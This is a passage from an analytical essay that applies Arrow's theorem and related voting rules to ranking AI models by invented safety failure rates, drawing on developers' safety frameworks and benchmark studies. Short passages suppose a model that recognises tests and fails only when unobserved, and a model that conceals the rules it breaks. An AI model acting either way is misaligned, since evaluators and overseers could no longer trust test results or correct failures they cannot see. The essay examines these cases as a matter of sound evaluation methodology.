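Weak Pareto ranks B above the invented model D because B fails less often on all three criteria. D fails in 9 per cent of runs on harmful requests, 8 per cent on deception and 12 per cent on rule-breaking, against 2, 2 and 9 per cent for B. Weak Pareto doesn't determine the order of A, B and C in the invented table.

Suppose B also reveals patients' records in 60 per cent of runs and D in 1 per cent, but the evaluator never tested for this. A hospital would be right to choose D. The fault lies in the list of criteria, which omits privacy. Once privacy is added, B no longer does better than D on every criterion, so weak Pareto doesn't apply to the pair.

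The missing criterion can also be a combination of those already on the list. Suppose model X breaks a rule in 2 per cent of runs and lies about it every time, while model Y breaks a rule in 3 per cent of runs and lies in a different 3 per cent. X does each less often, yet Y may be safer, because a concealed violation is harder to correct. The evaluator needs a separate criterion for concealed violations.

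Adding a criterion can reduce the number of pairs of models to which weak Pareto applies, but can't increase it. If two models were equally likely to do better on each criterion, independently and without ties, one would beat the other on all three criteria a quarter of the time, but on all nine only 1 time in 256.

Those figures also hold for two models with identical true failure rates, so agreement among three criteria is weak evidence that one model is safer. Recorded rates are especially misleading when the models had different numbers of runs. Suppose that on each criterion X had no failures in 10 runs and Y had one in 1,000. X has the lower recorded rate everywhere, but its true rates could be as high as 26 per cent, while Y's are unlikely to exceed 0.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A cautious evaluator would rank Y first, and can do so without giving up weak Pareto by using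 the upper limits as the scores, since Y then does better on every criterion.

B's low rates might also come from recognising tests. If B recognised nine tests in ten and never failed those, its rates when it didn't suspect a test would be 20, 20 and 90 per cent. If D never recognised a test, D would be safer than B on all three criteria. Ranking D higher for that reason still relies on weak Pareto, applied to the true rates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles risks of severe harm, also proposes to correct the data when a model behaves differently in evaluations than in real use. OpenAI may find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a conservative upper bound.

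None of these cases is a reason to reject weak Pareto. The evaluator has to correct the scores or the list of criteria, whatever scoring rule she uses.

### Splitting one criterion into several

Suppose the evaluator replaces the harmful-requests criterion with four narrower ones, for weapons, fraud, hacking and drugs, and each model has the same failure rate on all four as on the original. The four new criteria form a majority, and an equal-weight sum counts harmful requests four times, so both rules now rank the models A, B, C, even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about the models.

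The split doesn't change how weak Pareto applies. B and C still do better than D on every criterion, and the condition still doesn't apply to any other pair. An exact copy of a criterion ranks every pair of models the same way as the original, so adding it can't create or remove agreement among the criteria.

In practice, the parts of a split criterion are only near-copies of it. If D complied with fewer requests about weapons than B did, B would no longer do better on every criterion. That is useful to know unless the difference is due to chance, in which case it is only a nuisance. But splitting can't create unanimity as long as the original rate is an average of the parts with the same weights for every model, because a model that does better on every part also does better on the average.

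### One criterion above all others

Non-dictatorship is the condition most open to doubt here, because ignoring a criterion doesn't wrong anyone the way ignoring a voter does. The condition rules out the view that any difference in catastrophic risk outweighs everything else. On that view, a model that is slightly less likely to help with a biological weapon is safer, however often it lies.

Philosophers of science have defended similar views. Okasha describes strict empiricists, who let a theory's fit with the data override every other virtue. Ernan McMullin gave accuracy a special role because it is an end in itself, while the other virtues are valuable only as signs of accuracy. Marcel Weber proposed fruitfulness as an acceptable dictator, arguing that science needn't weight its criteria equally. Stegenga replies that non-dictatorship allows unequal weights and only forbids letting one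 virtue determine every choice. This answers Weber's argument, but it doesn't show that a criterion shouldn't determine every choice if it matters incomparably more than the rest.

McMullin's reason would not justify strict priority for catastrophic risk. If deception mattered only as a sign that a model might cause a catastrophe, an evaluator should use the deception rate to estimate the risk of catastrophe rather than save it for breaking ties.

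Priority can take several forms:

- A *dictator* is a criterion on which a lower failure rate always brings a higher overall place. If two models tie on it, other criteria may decide between them.
- A *strong dictator* settles ties as well. Two models that tie on it also tie overall, so the other criteria have no influence.
- A *lexical order* lists the criteria by priority. The first criterion on which two models differ decides between them, much as the first differing letter decides the order of two words in a dictionary.

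A lexical order that compares models first on harmful requests and then on deception ranks the invented models in the order A, B, C. If B's rate on harmful requests were 1 per cent, the same as A's, a strong dictatorship of that criterion would rank A and B equally, but the lexical order would put B first because B deceives users less often.

A lexical order satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. It can compare any two models in any table, and it satisfies weak Pareto because a model that does better on every criterion does better on the first. It satisfies Arrow's independence condition because it ranks any two models using only their order on each criterion.

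The ranking is also transitive. Suppose model X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z. If all three have the same rate on every criterion, they tie. Otherwise, take the first criterion on which their rates are not all equal. X can't do worse than Y on it, and Y can't do worse than Z. Since the rates are not all equal, X does better than Z and so ranks higher.

### Choosing the order of priority

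Okasha objects that someone has to choose the complete order of priority. An empiricist who puts fit with the data first may not know whether simplicity or scope should break ties. Three criteria can be ranked in six ways, and nine criteria in 362,880. In the invented table, no two of the three original models tie on any criterion, so only the top criterion matters. Model A comes first if the top criterion is harmful requests, B if it is deception, and C if it is rule-breaking.

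An evaluator could avoid ordering all the criteria by giving priority to catastrophic risk alone and using a weighted sum of the others to break ties. But she would still need severity weights for the others, and catastrophic risk may cover several criteria. OpenAI, for example, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A strict order of priority would have to rank one above the other two.

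### A difference of 0.1 percentage points

Okasha gives more weight to a second objection, that data contain noise. A curve that passes through every data point fits the noise as well, which statisticians call overfitting, and it often predicts new points badly. Always preferring the theory that fits the data better is therefore a mistake, even for someone who cares only about accuracy. Strict priority among safety criteria has a similar problem, because chance differences in test results can decide the ranking.

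Suppose an evaluator adds a criterion against helping with a biological weapon and ranks it first. She tests B and D on it 1,000 times each. B fails three times and D fails twice.

| Invented failure rates (per cent) | Helping with a biological weapon | Complying with a harmful request | Deceiving the user | Breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Model D | 0.2 | 9 | 8 | 12 |

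The lexical order puts D above B because of a difference of one failure in 1,000 runs, although B does better by 7, 6 and 3 points on the other criteria. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.06 to 0.87 per cent for B and 0.02 to 0.72 per cent for D. The interval for the difference between them runs from roughly 0.3 percentage points in B's favour to 0.5 in D's.

Even if the recorded rates were exactly right, a repeat of the test would reverse the ranking and put B above D about four times in ten. B would have fewer failures than D in about 25 per cent of repeats and tie with it in about 17 per cent, and B wins ties because of its lower rate on harmful requests. The evaluator would need about 19,000 runs per model for a gap of 0.1 points to be as large as the usual margin of error.

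A large finite severity weight can cause the same problem. D also ranks first in a weighted sum if helping with a biological weapon counts more than 160 times as much as any other failure. But with any finite weight, B's other advantages outweigh a small enough gap on the first criterion. Under a lexical order, any gap on that criterion outweighs them, however small, so more testing only helps establish which model has the lower rate. With enough runs, exact ties become very rare, and the lower criteria almost never affect the ranking.

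When failures on the first criterion are rare, a lexical order can also end up ranking models by a lower one. If neither of two models had helped with a biological weapon in 1,000 runs, they would tie on that criterion, and their rates on harmful requests would decide the ranking. Yet either model's true rate of helping with a biological weapon could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

### Ignoring small differences

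A natural repair is to add a tolerance margin, so that two models tie on a criterion when their rates are close, and the next criterion decides. The size of the margin affects the ranking. Suppose the order of priority in the original invented table is harmful requests, deception, rule-breaking. Without a margin, the ranking is A, B, C. With a margin of one to five points on every criterion, A and B tie on harmful requests and B does better on deception, so the ranking is B, A, C.

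A margin of six points produces a cycle:

- A beats C on harmful requests, by 1 per cent to 8.
- C ties with B on harmful requests (8 and 2) and on deception (5 and 2), and beats B on rule-breaking, by 1 to 9.
- B ties with A on harmful requests (2 and 1) and beats A on deception, by 2 to 11.

A therefore ranks above C, C above B, and B above A. This cycle arises because A and B score close together on harmful requests, as do B and C, but A and C don't. Different criteria therefore decide the ranking of different pairs.

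Okasha points out in a note that Arrow's theorem doesn't need ties on each criterion to be transitive, as long as strict preferences are. Strict preferences remain transitive when a criterion uses a margin. If X beats Y by more than six points, and Y beats Z by more than six, X beats Z by more than twelve. The theorem therefore still covers criteria with margins.

Margins can also violate weak Pareto. With a margin of six points, a model that scored five points better than another on every criterion would only tie with it. If one model failed in 5 of 100 runs on each of nine criteria and the other failed in 10 of 100 on each, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference, so caution about sampling error would be a weak reason to call them tied.

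Sorting the rates into fixed bands avoids the cycle, because two models that share a band with a third also share it with each other. The evaluator then has to set the boundaries, as with pass marks, and rates as close as 4.9 and 5.1 per cent may be put in different bands.

### Priority in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers prioritize some risks without ranking models by them. OpenAI's framework concentrates on severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are badly injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. Its thresholds apply to a model's capabilities, whereas a failure rate measures how often a model misbehaves. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of the three tracked categories needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

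*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the company kept using the Critical threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold determined what OpenAI had to do before release but didn't rank Astra against other models.

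Under limits of this kind, as in a lexical order, a model can't make up for crossing the cybersecurity threshold by being harmless in biology. But unlike in a lexical order, a small difference between two models matters only if a threshold lies between them. OpenAI also gives biological tests priority over chemical ones when judging the combined category, because biological threats could be more severe. This doesn't mean that even the smallest difference in biological risk outweighs every difference in chemical risk.

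Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to separate policies and research. It matches levels of capability with the protections they require. Anthropic also commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. If catastrophic risk had strict priority, a benefit could justify those risks only by lowering the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic makes this kind of argument against pausing alone, saying that developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

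## Independence from the other models tested

Averaging failure rates violates Arrow's independence condition but satisfies score independence, so model C's results don't affect whether A ranks above B. Many leaderboards violate score independence too. Readers can easily miss this because each model is listed with a single score that seems to depend only on that model.

### Average ranks and win rates

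One common way of giving it up is to rank the models on each criterion and average the ranks. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who described it in 1781. HELM's mean win rate produces the same order. If there are m models and no ties, the model in place r on a criterion beats m − r of its m − 1 rivals. Its mean win rate over all criteria is therefore

(m − average rank) / (m − 1).

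Gordienko and colleagues observe that benchmarks increasingly use Borda scores. Their example is MTEB, which tests how well models turn texts into lists of numbers that capture the texts' meaning.

In the invented table, every model comes first once, second once and last once, so all three tie with an average rank of 2. Suppose we add an invented model E, with failure rates of 5 per cent on harmful requests, 47 per cent on deception and 5 per cent on rule-breaking. E does worse than A on every criterion, so no buyer who could have A would want E. But E does better than C on harmful requests, which moves C from third to fourth on that criterion, and better than B on rule-breaking, which moves B from third to fourth there. A's ranks don't change, so A now comes first with an average rank of 2, while B and C tie at 2.33.

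A's developer could therefore help A by entering a bad model of its own. Ten copies of E would raise the average ranks of B and C to 5.33 and leave A's at 2.

Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition concerns changes in scores, whereas adding E changes the list of models. Under average ranks, either kind of change can alter the order of the other models. If E had been on the list from the start and had done worse than the others on everything, A, B and C would have tied. If E had then improved to its present rates, A would have come first.

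*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* points out that majority voting doesn't have this weakness. In the invented table, however, majority voting produces a cycle with or without E.

### Stretching each criterion to fit the models

Another method keeps some information about the size of the gaps between failure rates. On each criterion, the evaluator subtracts the lowest failure rate from every model's rate and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so the best model scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The evaluator then adds up these range-normalised scores, a method social choice theorists call relative utilitarianism.

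| Range-normalised scores (invented data) | Harmful requests | Deception, without E | Deception, with E | Rule-breaking | Sum without E | Sum with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Model C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Model E | 0.57 | – | 1 | 0.50 | – | 2.07 |

Lower is better, so the order is B, A, C without E and A, C, B with E. Adding E moves B from first to last among the original three, though none of them has changed.

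The sum is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of 1/7, 1/9 and 1/8, each of which is one divided by the range of a criterion. Including E widens the range on deception from 9 points to 45, which cuts the weight on deception to a fifth of what it was. Without E, one point of rule-breaking counts as much as 1.125 points of deception. With E, it counts as much as 5.625, although nobody has decided that deception matters less. A less extreme E would also change the ranking, since A overtakes B once E's deception rate exceeds about 12.1 per cent, and C overtakes B once it exceeds 23 per cent.

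The retraining example from the first section gives an even stranger result. When A's deception rate falls from 11 to 6 per cent, A is still the worst of the three on deception and still scores 1, so its sum stays at 1.25. C's sum rises from 1.33 to 1.75, because its unchanged rate of 5 per cent is now closer to the worst. A's sum will not fall until its deception rate drops below C's. Under a plain average, the same retraining moved A from last place to first.

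In return, these rules don't depend on the units used for each criterion. Doubling the rule-breaking column moved first place from B to C in a plain sum, but it leaves the range-normalised scores at 0.25, 1 and 0. No positive linear map of a criterion's scores changes its range-normalised scores, and no increasing function changes the average ranks. Because both rules use the other models to set the scale, they avoid the impossibility without assuming that scores are comparable across criteria.

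### Comparisons by another route

These rules illustrate Baccelli's point that using "irrelevant" alternatives indirectly introduces comparisons between measures. Range normalisation treats the gap between the best and worst models on deception as equal to the gap between the best and worst on rule-breaking. Averaging ranks treats a one-place difference in rank as equal on every measure.

Baccelli thinks these comparisons are of different kinds. Range normalisation compares information about the scores themselves. Counting the models C beats is harder to classify, but he concludes that it compares something other than the quantity the scores measure, because ranks don't show how far apart two models are.

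He also works out how much score independence each rule retains. If the scores of A and B don't change, range normalisation keeps their order fixed as long as the range on each criterion stays the same, and average ranks keep it fixed as long as the number of models between them on each criterion stays the same. E separated A from B in the ranks only because it falls between them on rule-breaking. On the other two criteria it does worse than both, so it has no effect on the pair.

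In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin (2024) calls Arrow's condition "unjustifiably stringent" because it prevents a voting rule from taking into account how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. His modified condition retains the part he considers worth keeping, which rules out spoilers (candidates who change the result between two others by drawing support away from one of them). Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies this condition together with several axioms that almost all voting rules satisfy.

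This is a good argument for elections, where a ballot shows only an order, so the number of candidates ranked between two others may be the best available clue to how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. It is much weaker for failure rates. If model A breaks a rule in 3 per cent of runs and model B in 9 per cent, the evaluator can see the gap without counting the models between them. That count would also be a poor guide, since it depends on how many developers happened to release a model with a rate between 3 and 9 per cent.

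### Zhang and Hardt's experiments

In 2024, Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings could change in this way. They took eleven benchmarks that ranked models by mean win rate. One tested programming, three came from HELM, and seven came from HEIM, a similar suite for image generators. On each benchmark, they ranked the top fifth of the models against one another, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change that ranking most if added.

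On more than half of the benchmarks, some model could move by at least half the length of the list. On the HEIM benchmarks, that meant only two places, because each benchmark covered 26 models and the list was the top fifth, or about five models. On a HEIM test of the beauty of images, the additions reversed about 40 per cent of the pairs. Since the search looked for the most disruptive set, these results show what could happen to a leaderboard but are little guide to what an ordinary new release would do.

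Zhang and Hardt also measured how much the tasks on a benchmark disagreed about the order of the models, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. The more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the ranking was. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.61 with instability measured by reversed pairs and 0.50 with instability measured by the largest move. A benchmark whose tasks all agree is perfectly stable, but any one of its tasks would give the same ranking.

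For seven benchmarks that average scores, they needed a different test, because adding a model can't change the order of two others there. They simulated replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact and a model that guesses would score p, a score of s becomes

α × s + (1 − α) × p.

This shrinks every gap on the task by the same factor and doesn't change the order on that task. Disagreement between tasks now had a correlation of 0.96 with instability when measured by reversed pairs, and 0.77 when measured by the largest move. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, 54 per cent of the pairs could reverse, compared with 12 per cent on SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike.

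The two experiments test different things. Shrinking the gaps on a task to a share α has the same effect on an average as multiplying the task's weight by α, and the search could reduce a weight to a hundredth or less of its original value. The second experiment therefore shows that averages depend on weights, as the invented table does. With at least half of every task's answers intact, 13 per cent of OpenLLM's pairs could still reverse. This is perhaps the more useful figure, since few people would defend weighting one exam subject a hundred times as heavily as another.

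Gordienko and colleagues later found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects of an exam. HELM, part of which had already dropped win rates, is now in maintenance mode, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined the removal of models from Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena. It found that the operators had silently retired many models and that these removals made the rankings less reliable.

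### Whether it matters in practice

Engineers had a version of this argument two decades earlier. Many design teams compare their options in pairs, record the results in a chart and add up each option's wins. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) showed that such charts give the same results as the Borda count, so the charts also violate independence. Dym and his colleagues called the theoretical consequences "devastating" but doubted that the practical ones were.

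Published safety scores allow a small check. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages scores from five benchmarks, each between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced the results of six models, all now more than a year old. GPT-5 had the highest average (0.98), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.97), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick (both 0.91), DeepSeek R1 (0.87) and Grok 4 (0.84). Using average ranks or range normalisation instead gives the same order, with Gemini ahead of Llama.

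Removing one model at a time tests how far the order depends on which models are included. Under range normalisation, five of the six removals leave the order of the remaining models unchanged. The sixth, dropping R1, moves Gemini ahead of Claude into second place, although R1 was far behind both overall. R1 had the lowest score on XSTest, which checks, among other things, whether a model refuses harmless requests. It scored 0.95, against 0.96 for Claude and 0.99 for Gemini. Without R1, Claude has the lowest score on that benchmark, and its range-normalised score there falls from 0.25 to 0. Claude's sum, where higher is better, falls from 3.65 to 3.40, while Gemini's stays at 3.56. Under average ranks, the same removal leaves the two models tied.

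Dym and colleagues may well be right about most lists most of the time, but their doubt applies better to an engineering team than to a public leaderboard. A team draws up its own options and compares them once, and no member gains by adding a bad design. On a leaderboard, developers decide which models to release, and they care about the result.

### When dependence is acceptable

Dependence on other models is easiest to defend when nobody can interpret the scores without them. Suppose a judge rates models from 1 to 10 on tone and never gives anything below 6 or above 8. The evaluator learns from the other ratings that this judge uses a narrow part of the scale, and can stretch the ratings to correct for it. If the judge then gave another model a 2, that would be evidence about what a 6 means. An evaluator can interpret failure rates without this correction, because model A deceives users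 in 11 of 100 runs whether or not model E exists.

Range normalisation can also distort scores once developers have nearly eliminated a kind of failure. If the models' failure rates on some criterion range from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent, the best model scores 0 and the worst scores 1. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point, probably due to chance, then counts as much as the difference between the best and worst models on deception.

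Some questions are about relative standing. A prize for the developer furthest ahead of its rivals has to take the rivals into account. A hospital choosing among three bids after the deadline is in a similar but milder position, since no fourth bid can arrive and change the ranking. It would still be wise to check whether leaving out any one bid changes the order of the other two. If it does, the choice depends on a bid the hospital may not intend to accept.

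That justification doesn't apply to a public ranking that people consult for months. The list of models it ranks keeps changing, and a developer whose model fell from first place to third as a result would reasonably ask what it had done wrong.

### Fixed end points and reference models

The evaluator can restore score independence by fixing the scale in advance, for example by keeping the ranges from the first test of A, B and C. E then scores (47 − 2)/9 = 5 on deception, and its sum is about 6.07. The sums for A, B and C remain 1.25, 1.14 and 1.33. But the weights of 1/7, 1/9 and 1/8 are now permanent, and the only reason for them is that A, B and C were the models available for the first test.

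End points chosen independently of the models still act as weights. HELM Safety uses 0 and 1 for every benchmark. Among the six models above, scores on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests and attacks, run from 0.40 to 0.98, while no other benchmark has a spread above 0.08. The average therefore ranks the models almost exactly as HarmBench does, with only Gemini and Llama, which are 0.01 apart on HarmBench, changing places. Kaiyom and colleagues may be content with that, since resistance to attack matters and the models differ most on it, but a reader would be wrong to assume that the five benchmarks affect the order equally.

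Like fixed end points, dividing by the failure rates of a fixed reference model keeps a model's score independent of the other models tested. The better the reference does on a criterion, the more each failure on that criterion counts, which is why each of the three models in the earlier table came first when it was the reference. With A as the reference, a harmful answer counts eleven times as much as a lie, but with C it counts only five-eighths as much. A model that never fails on some criterion can't be the reference, because the evaluator would have to divide by zero.

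### How AILuminate uses its reference

*AILuminate* tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice, with 1,000 official prompts for each. The overall score is the percentage of unsafe answers across all prompts, so every category has equal weight. The benchmark then divides this percentage by the reference system's overall percentage. Dividing every model's score by the same number can't change their order, so the reference only determines where the boundaries between overall grades fall.

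The benchmark also grades each hazard separately, against the reference's percentage for that hazard. If a buyer averaged the 12 resulting ratios, the reference's percentages would act as weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference gave unsafe answers to 0.5 per cent of prompts about weapons and 5 per cent of prompts about financial advice. An unsafe answer about weapons would then count ten times as much as one about financial advice. This weighting would arise only because the reference happened to handle weapons well, though many people might welcome it. AILuminate's overall grade avoids the problem by pooling the answers across hazards before dividing by the reference's percentage.

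A reference also helps when the judge is unreliable. AILuminate's automatic judge tends to flag safe answers as unsafe, and its designers argue that the same bias in the reference's score largely offsets the effect on grades. Missed failures cancel exactly, because they shrink both percentages by the same factor, but false alarms cancel only partly. They move every ratio towards 1 and make models look more alike than they are. For example, if a model's true failure rate is 1 per cent and the reference's is 2 per cent, the ratio is 0.5. A judge that caught every real failure but also flagged 3 per cent of safe answers would record about 4.0 and 4.9 per cent, a ratio of 0.8.

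AILuminate's reference isn't fixed, either. It takes the worse score of the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The designers expect it to improve over time and so raise the standard for everyone. This could happen suddenly. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, most of them from 2024. One of them, Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B, is graded "Very Good", which means its rate of unsafe answers is at most half the reference's. If another small open model matched Gemma, the reference rate would fall by at least half, and the ratio of every other system's rate to the reference's would at least double. A system that now does exactly as well as the reference would drop from "Good" to "Fair" or lower, even though its own percentage of unsafe answers and its rank relative to the other systems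 hadn't changed.

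## Pass marks, grades and incomplete rankings

AILuminate's grades can change even when no model has changed, because the boundaries between grades depend on the reference system. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the boundaries in advance. She may need only one boundary, between acceptable and unacceptable failure rates.

Suppose she sets a pass mark of 10 per cent on each criterion in the invented table and approves a model only if it passes all three. A fails because it deceives the user in 11 per cent of runs, while B and C pass. If she lowers the mark to 8.5 per cent, B also fails, because it breaks a rule in 9 per cent of runs, and only C passes. The marks can also differ between criteria. With marks of 5 per cent on harmful requests, 12 per cent on deception and 5 per cent on rule-breaking, only A passes. With marks of 5, 5 and 10 per cent, in the same order, only B passes.

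### Counting failed criteria

In *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001), Christian List asked how much a line of this kind helps with ranking. He assumed that a person's welfare scores show only the order of the options and which of them fall below a fixed line. This is slightly more information than Arrow allowed, and List found that it opens "new, albeit limited" ways around the theorem.

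One such rule ranks models by how many criteria they fail and breaks ties with a criterion chosen in advance. With a pass mark of 10 per cent, the order is B, C, A if deception is the tie-breaker and C, B, A if rule-breaking is. The rule always returns a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies weak Pareto and score independence. The tie-breaker isn't a dictator, because a model that does worse on it can still rank higher by failing fewer criteria.

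The rule needs a tie-breaker. With a pass mark of 12 per cent, B and the invented model D (9, 8 and 12 per cent) both pass everything, so they would tie although B does better on every criterion. The evaluator can't replace the tie-breaker with something fairer, such as a vote among the criteria. If every model on a list passes everything, she may stretch or squeeze the scores on each criterion as long as none crosses the pass mark, so only their order matters. Arrow's theorem then applies to these tables, and one criterion must decide every comparison in them. The pass mark helps to compare a model that fails with one that passes, but not models that all pass.

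Counting failed criteria also ignores how far a model is from the mark. A model that failed in 9.9 per cent of runs on every criterion would rank above A, although we would expect it to fail about twice as often in total. Chance is most likely to change whether a model passes when its true rate is near the mark. If B's true rate of rule-breaking is 9 per cent, its recorded rate will exceed a 10 per cent mark in about 29 per cent of tests with 100 runs. An evaluator who recorded a rate of 9 per cent would need about 2,200 runs to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 10 per cent.

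### Grades and majority judgement

A pass mark divides the failure rates into two grades, and a scale with more grades discards less information. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) argues that voters and judges should grade candidates instead of ranking them. It interprets Arrow's theorem as showing that "without a common language, there can be no consistent collective decision."

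If every criterion uses the same grades, an evaluator can say that a Fair on rule-breaking is worse than a Good on deception. The worst-case rule requires such comparisons of levels across criteria, and separate rankings don't allow them.

Balinski and Laraki's own method, majority judgement, uses the middle grade. Applied to safety criteria of equal weight, it works like this:

1. Give each model a grade on each criterion.
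2. Put each model's grades in order and find the middle one.
3. Rank the models by their middle grades.
4. If two models tie, compare the grades on either side of the middle. If neither model has the better pair, the one whose two grades are closer together ranks higher. If the pairs are identical, move outwards.

Suppose the evaluator grades a failure rate of up to 1 per cent as Excellent, up to 3 per cent as Very Good, up to 6 per cent as Good, up to 10 per cent as Fair, and anything higher as Poor.

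| Grades (invented data) | Harmful requests | Deception | Rule-breaking | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Excellent | Poor | Very Good | Very Good |
| Model B | Very Good | Very Good | Fair | Very Good |
| Model C | Fair | Good | Excellent | Good |

C ranks last. A and B tie on the middle grade, but B ranks first because its other grades, Very Good and Fair, are closer together than A's, Excellent and Poor.

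The ranking depends on where the evaluator sets the grade boundaries. If she lowers the boundary between Fair and Poor from 10 to 8.5 per cent, B's grade for rule-breaking falls to Poor. A and B then have the same middle and worst grades, but A has the better top grade, so A comes first. If she also raises the upper limit for Very Good from 3 to 5 per cent, C's middle grade rises to Very Good, and C comes first because its worst grade is Fair rather than Poor.

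A larger problem for safety scores is that majority judgement can give the top grade to a model with a severe failing. A model that never complied with a harmful request or broke a rule, but deceived every user, would receive two Excellents and a Poor. Its middle grade would be Excellent, so it would beat A, B and C. Balinski and Laraki designed the method for judges and voters, who may exaggerate. Sports such as figure skating often discard the highest and lowest marks for the same reason. When several judges grade the same performance, an extreme grade may well be a mistake or a manipulation. But safety criteria measure different kinds of behaviour, so an extreme grade on one of them may be the most important result.

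### Grading scientific theories

In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) applies majority judgement to Kuhn's problem of choosing between scientific theories. He adapts a theorem of Balinski and Laraki to show that infinitely many rules satisfy eight conditions similar to Arrow's when scientists submit grades. Some of these rules give each grade a number of points and average the points. He objects that nothing justifies the choice of points, and that a single mistaken grade always affects the average.

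He therefore adds a condition of error-proofness. If theory X ranks at least as high as theory Y, but Y has the higher grade on some criterion, changing the grades on that criterion must not raise Y's overall grade or lower X's. No rule satisfies both this condition for every pair of theories and the other eight conditions. But majority judgement is the only rule that satisfies all nine if error-proofness applies only to pairs where the higher one theory's grade on a criterion, the lower the other's.

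This helps protect the ranking from a faulty judge. If a judge's false alarms had raised A's recorded deception rate from 11 to 60 per cent, A would still be graded Poor and keep the same place. But the same would be true if A really did deceive users that often.

Majority judgement still needs weights. In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer grades Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity. Copernicus's theory gets Good, Bad and Very Good on the same criteria. With equal weights, Ptolemy's theory wins because its grades are closer together, but doubling the weight on simplicity makes Copernicus's theory the winner. Boyer-Kassem thinks this flexibility helps explain Kuhn's claim that there is no unique algorithm for choosing between theories.

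When several people grade theories on several criteria, the order in which their grades are combined can also change the result. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists and three criteria in which two theories each receive four Goods and five Fairs. One theory wins if each scientist's grades are combined first, and the other wins if each criterion's grades are combined first. A panel of safety judges would have to choose between these two orders.

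### Points for grades

Wulf Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich defend the points that Boyer-Kassem rejects. In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* (2015), they assign scores to verbal verdicts on each criterion. Their method produces a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions reworded for numerical scores.

If the evaluator gives 4 points for Excellent, 3 for Very Good, 2 for Good, 1 for Fair and 0 for Poor, the three invented models tie at 7 points each. A comes last if Poor scores −1 instead, because only A has a Poor, and B comes last if Excellent scores 5 instead, because only B has no Excellent. The evaluator therefore has to decide how the gap between Fair and Poor compares with the gap between Excellent and Very Good, and she can't work that out from the grades alone.

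### Whether "poor" means the same on every criterion

The examples above used the same boundaries for every criterion, but few people would rate a model excellent if it helped with a biological weapon in 1 per cent of runs. An evaluator who wants a grade to mean the same thing on every criterion has to set stricter boundaries for more serious failures. To do that, she has to judge how bad one kind of failure is compared with another, as she would if she chose severity weights.

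A stricter boundary, unlike a severity weight, can favour the model that does worst on the measure being tightened. Suppose she halves all the boundaries for deception because she now thinks it twice as serious as she first did. B's grade on deception falls from Very Good to Good, and C's from Good to Fair. A's is already Poor and can't fall further. The middle grades are now Very Good for A, Good for B and Fair for C, so A comes first, although it deceives users more than twice as often as either rival.

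University grades raise a similar problem. *What Does A Grade Mean?* explains that a grade reflects both the student's performance and the conditions of the course, so comparing grades from different courses can put the weaker student ahead. If enough students take several courses, their overlapping results can reveal which courses have harsh grading. Safety evaluators usually give every model the same tests, so they have plenty of overlap. But that overlap can show only that one test is harder for models than another, not whether a Poor on deception is as bad as a Poor on rule-breaking.

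If the grade boundaries on different criteria have no known relation, a Fair and a Poor on one criterion show only which model did better on that criterion. The grades then give no more information than a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Morreau's *Supergrading* shows that when several people grade the same items, differences in their standards can help to distinguish more of the items. For example, one judge might fail any model that deceives users in more than 10 per cent of runs, while another might fail any that does so in more than 4 per cent. Model B passes with both judges, C with one and A with neither, so together the judges can rank three models that neither could fully rank alone. This works because both judges are measuring deception, so the method doesn't help with comparing deception and rule-breaking.

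### Ranking only the clear cases

An evaluator who distrusts weights, pass marks and grades can limit herself to comparisons that need none of them. She ranks one model above another when it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. This rule works for every table and satisfies weak Pareto, Arrow's independence condition and non-dictatorship. Its rankings are transitive but not complete.

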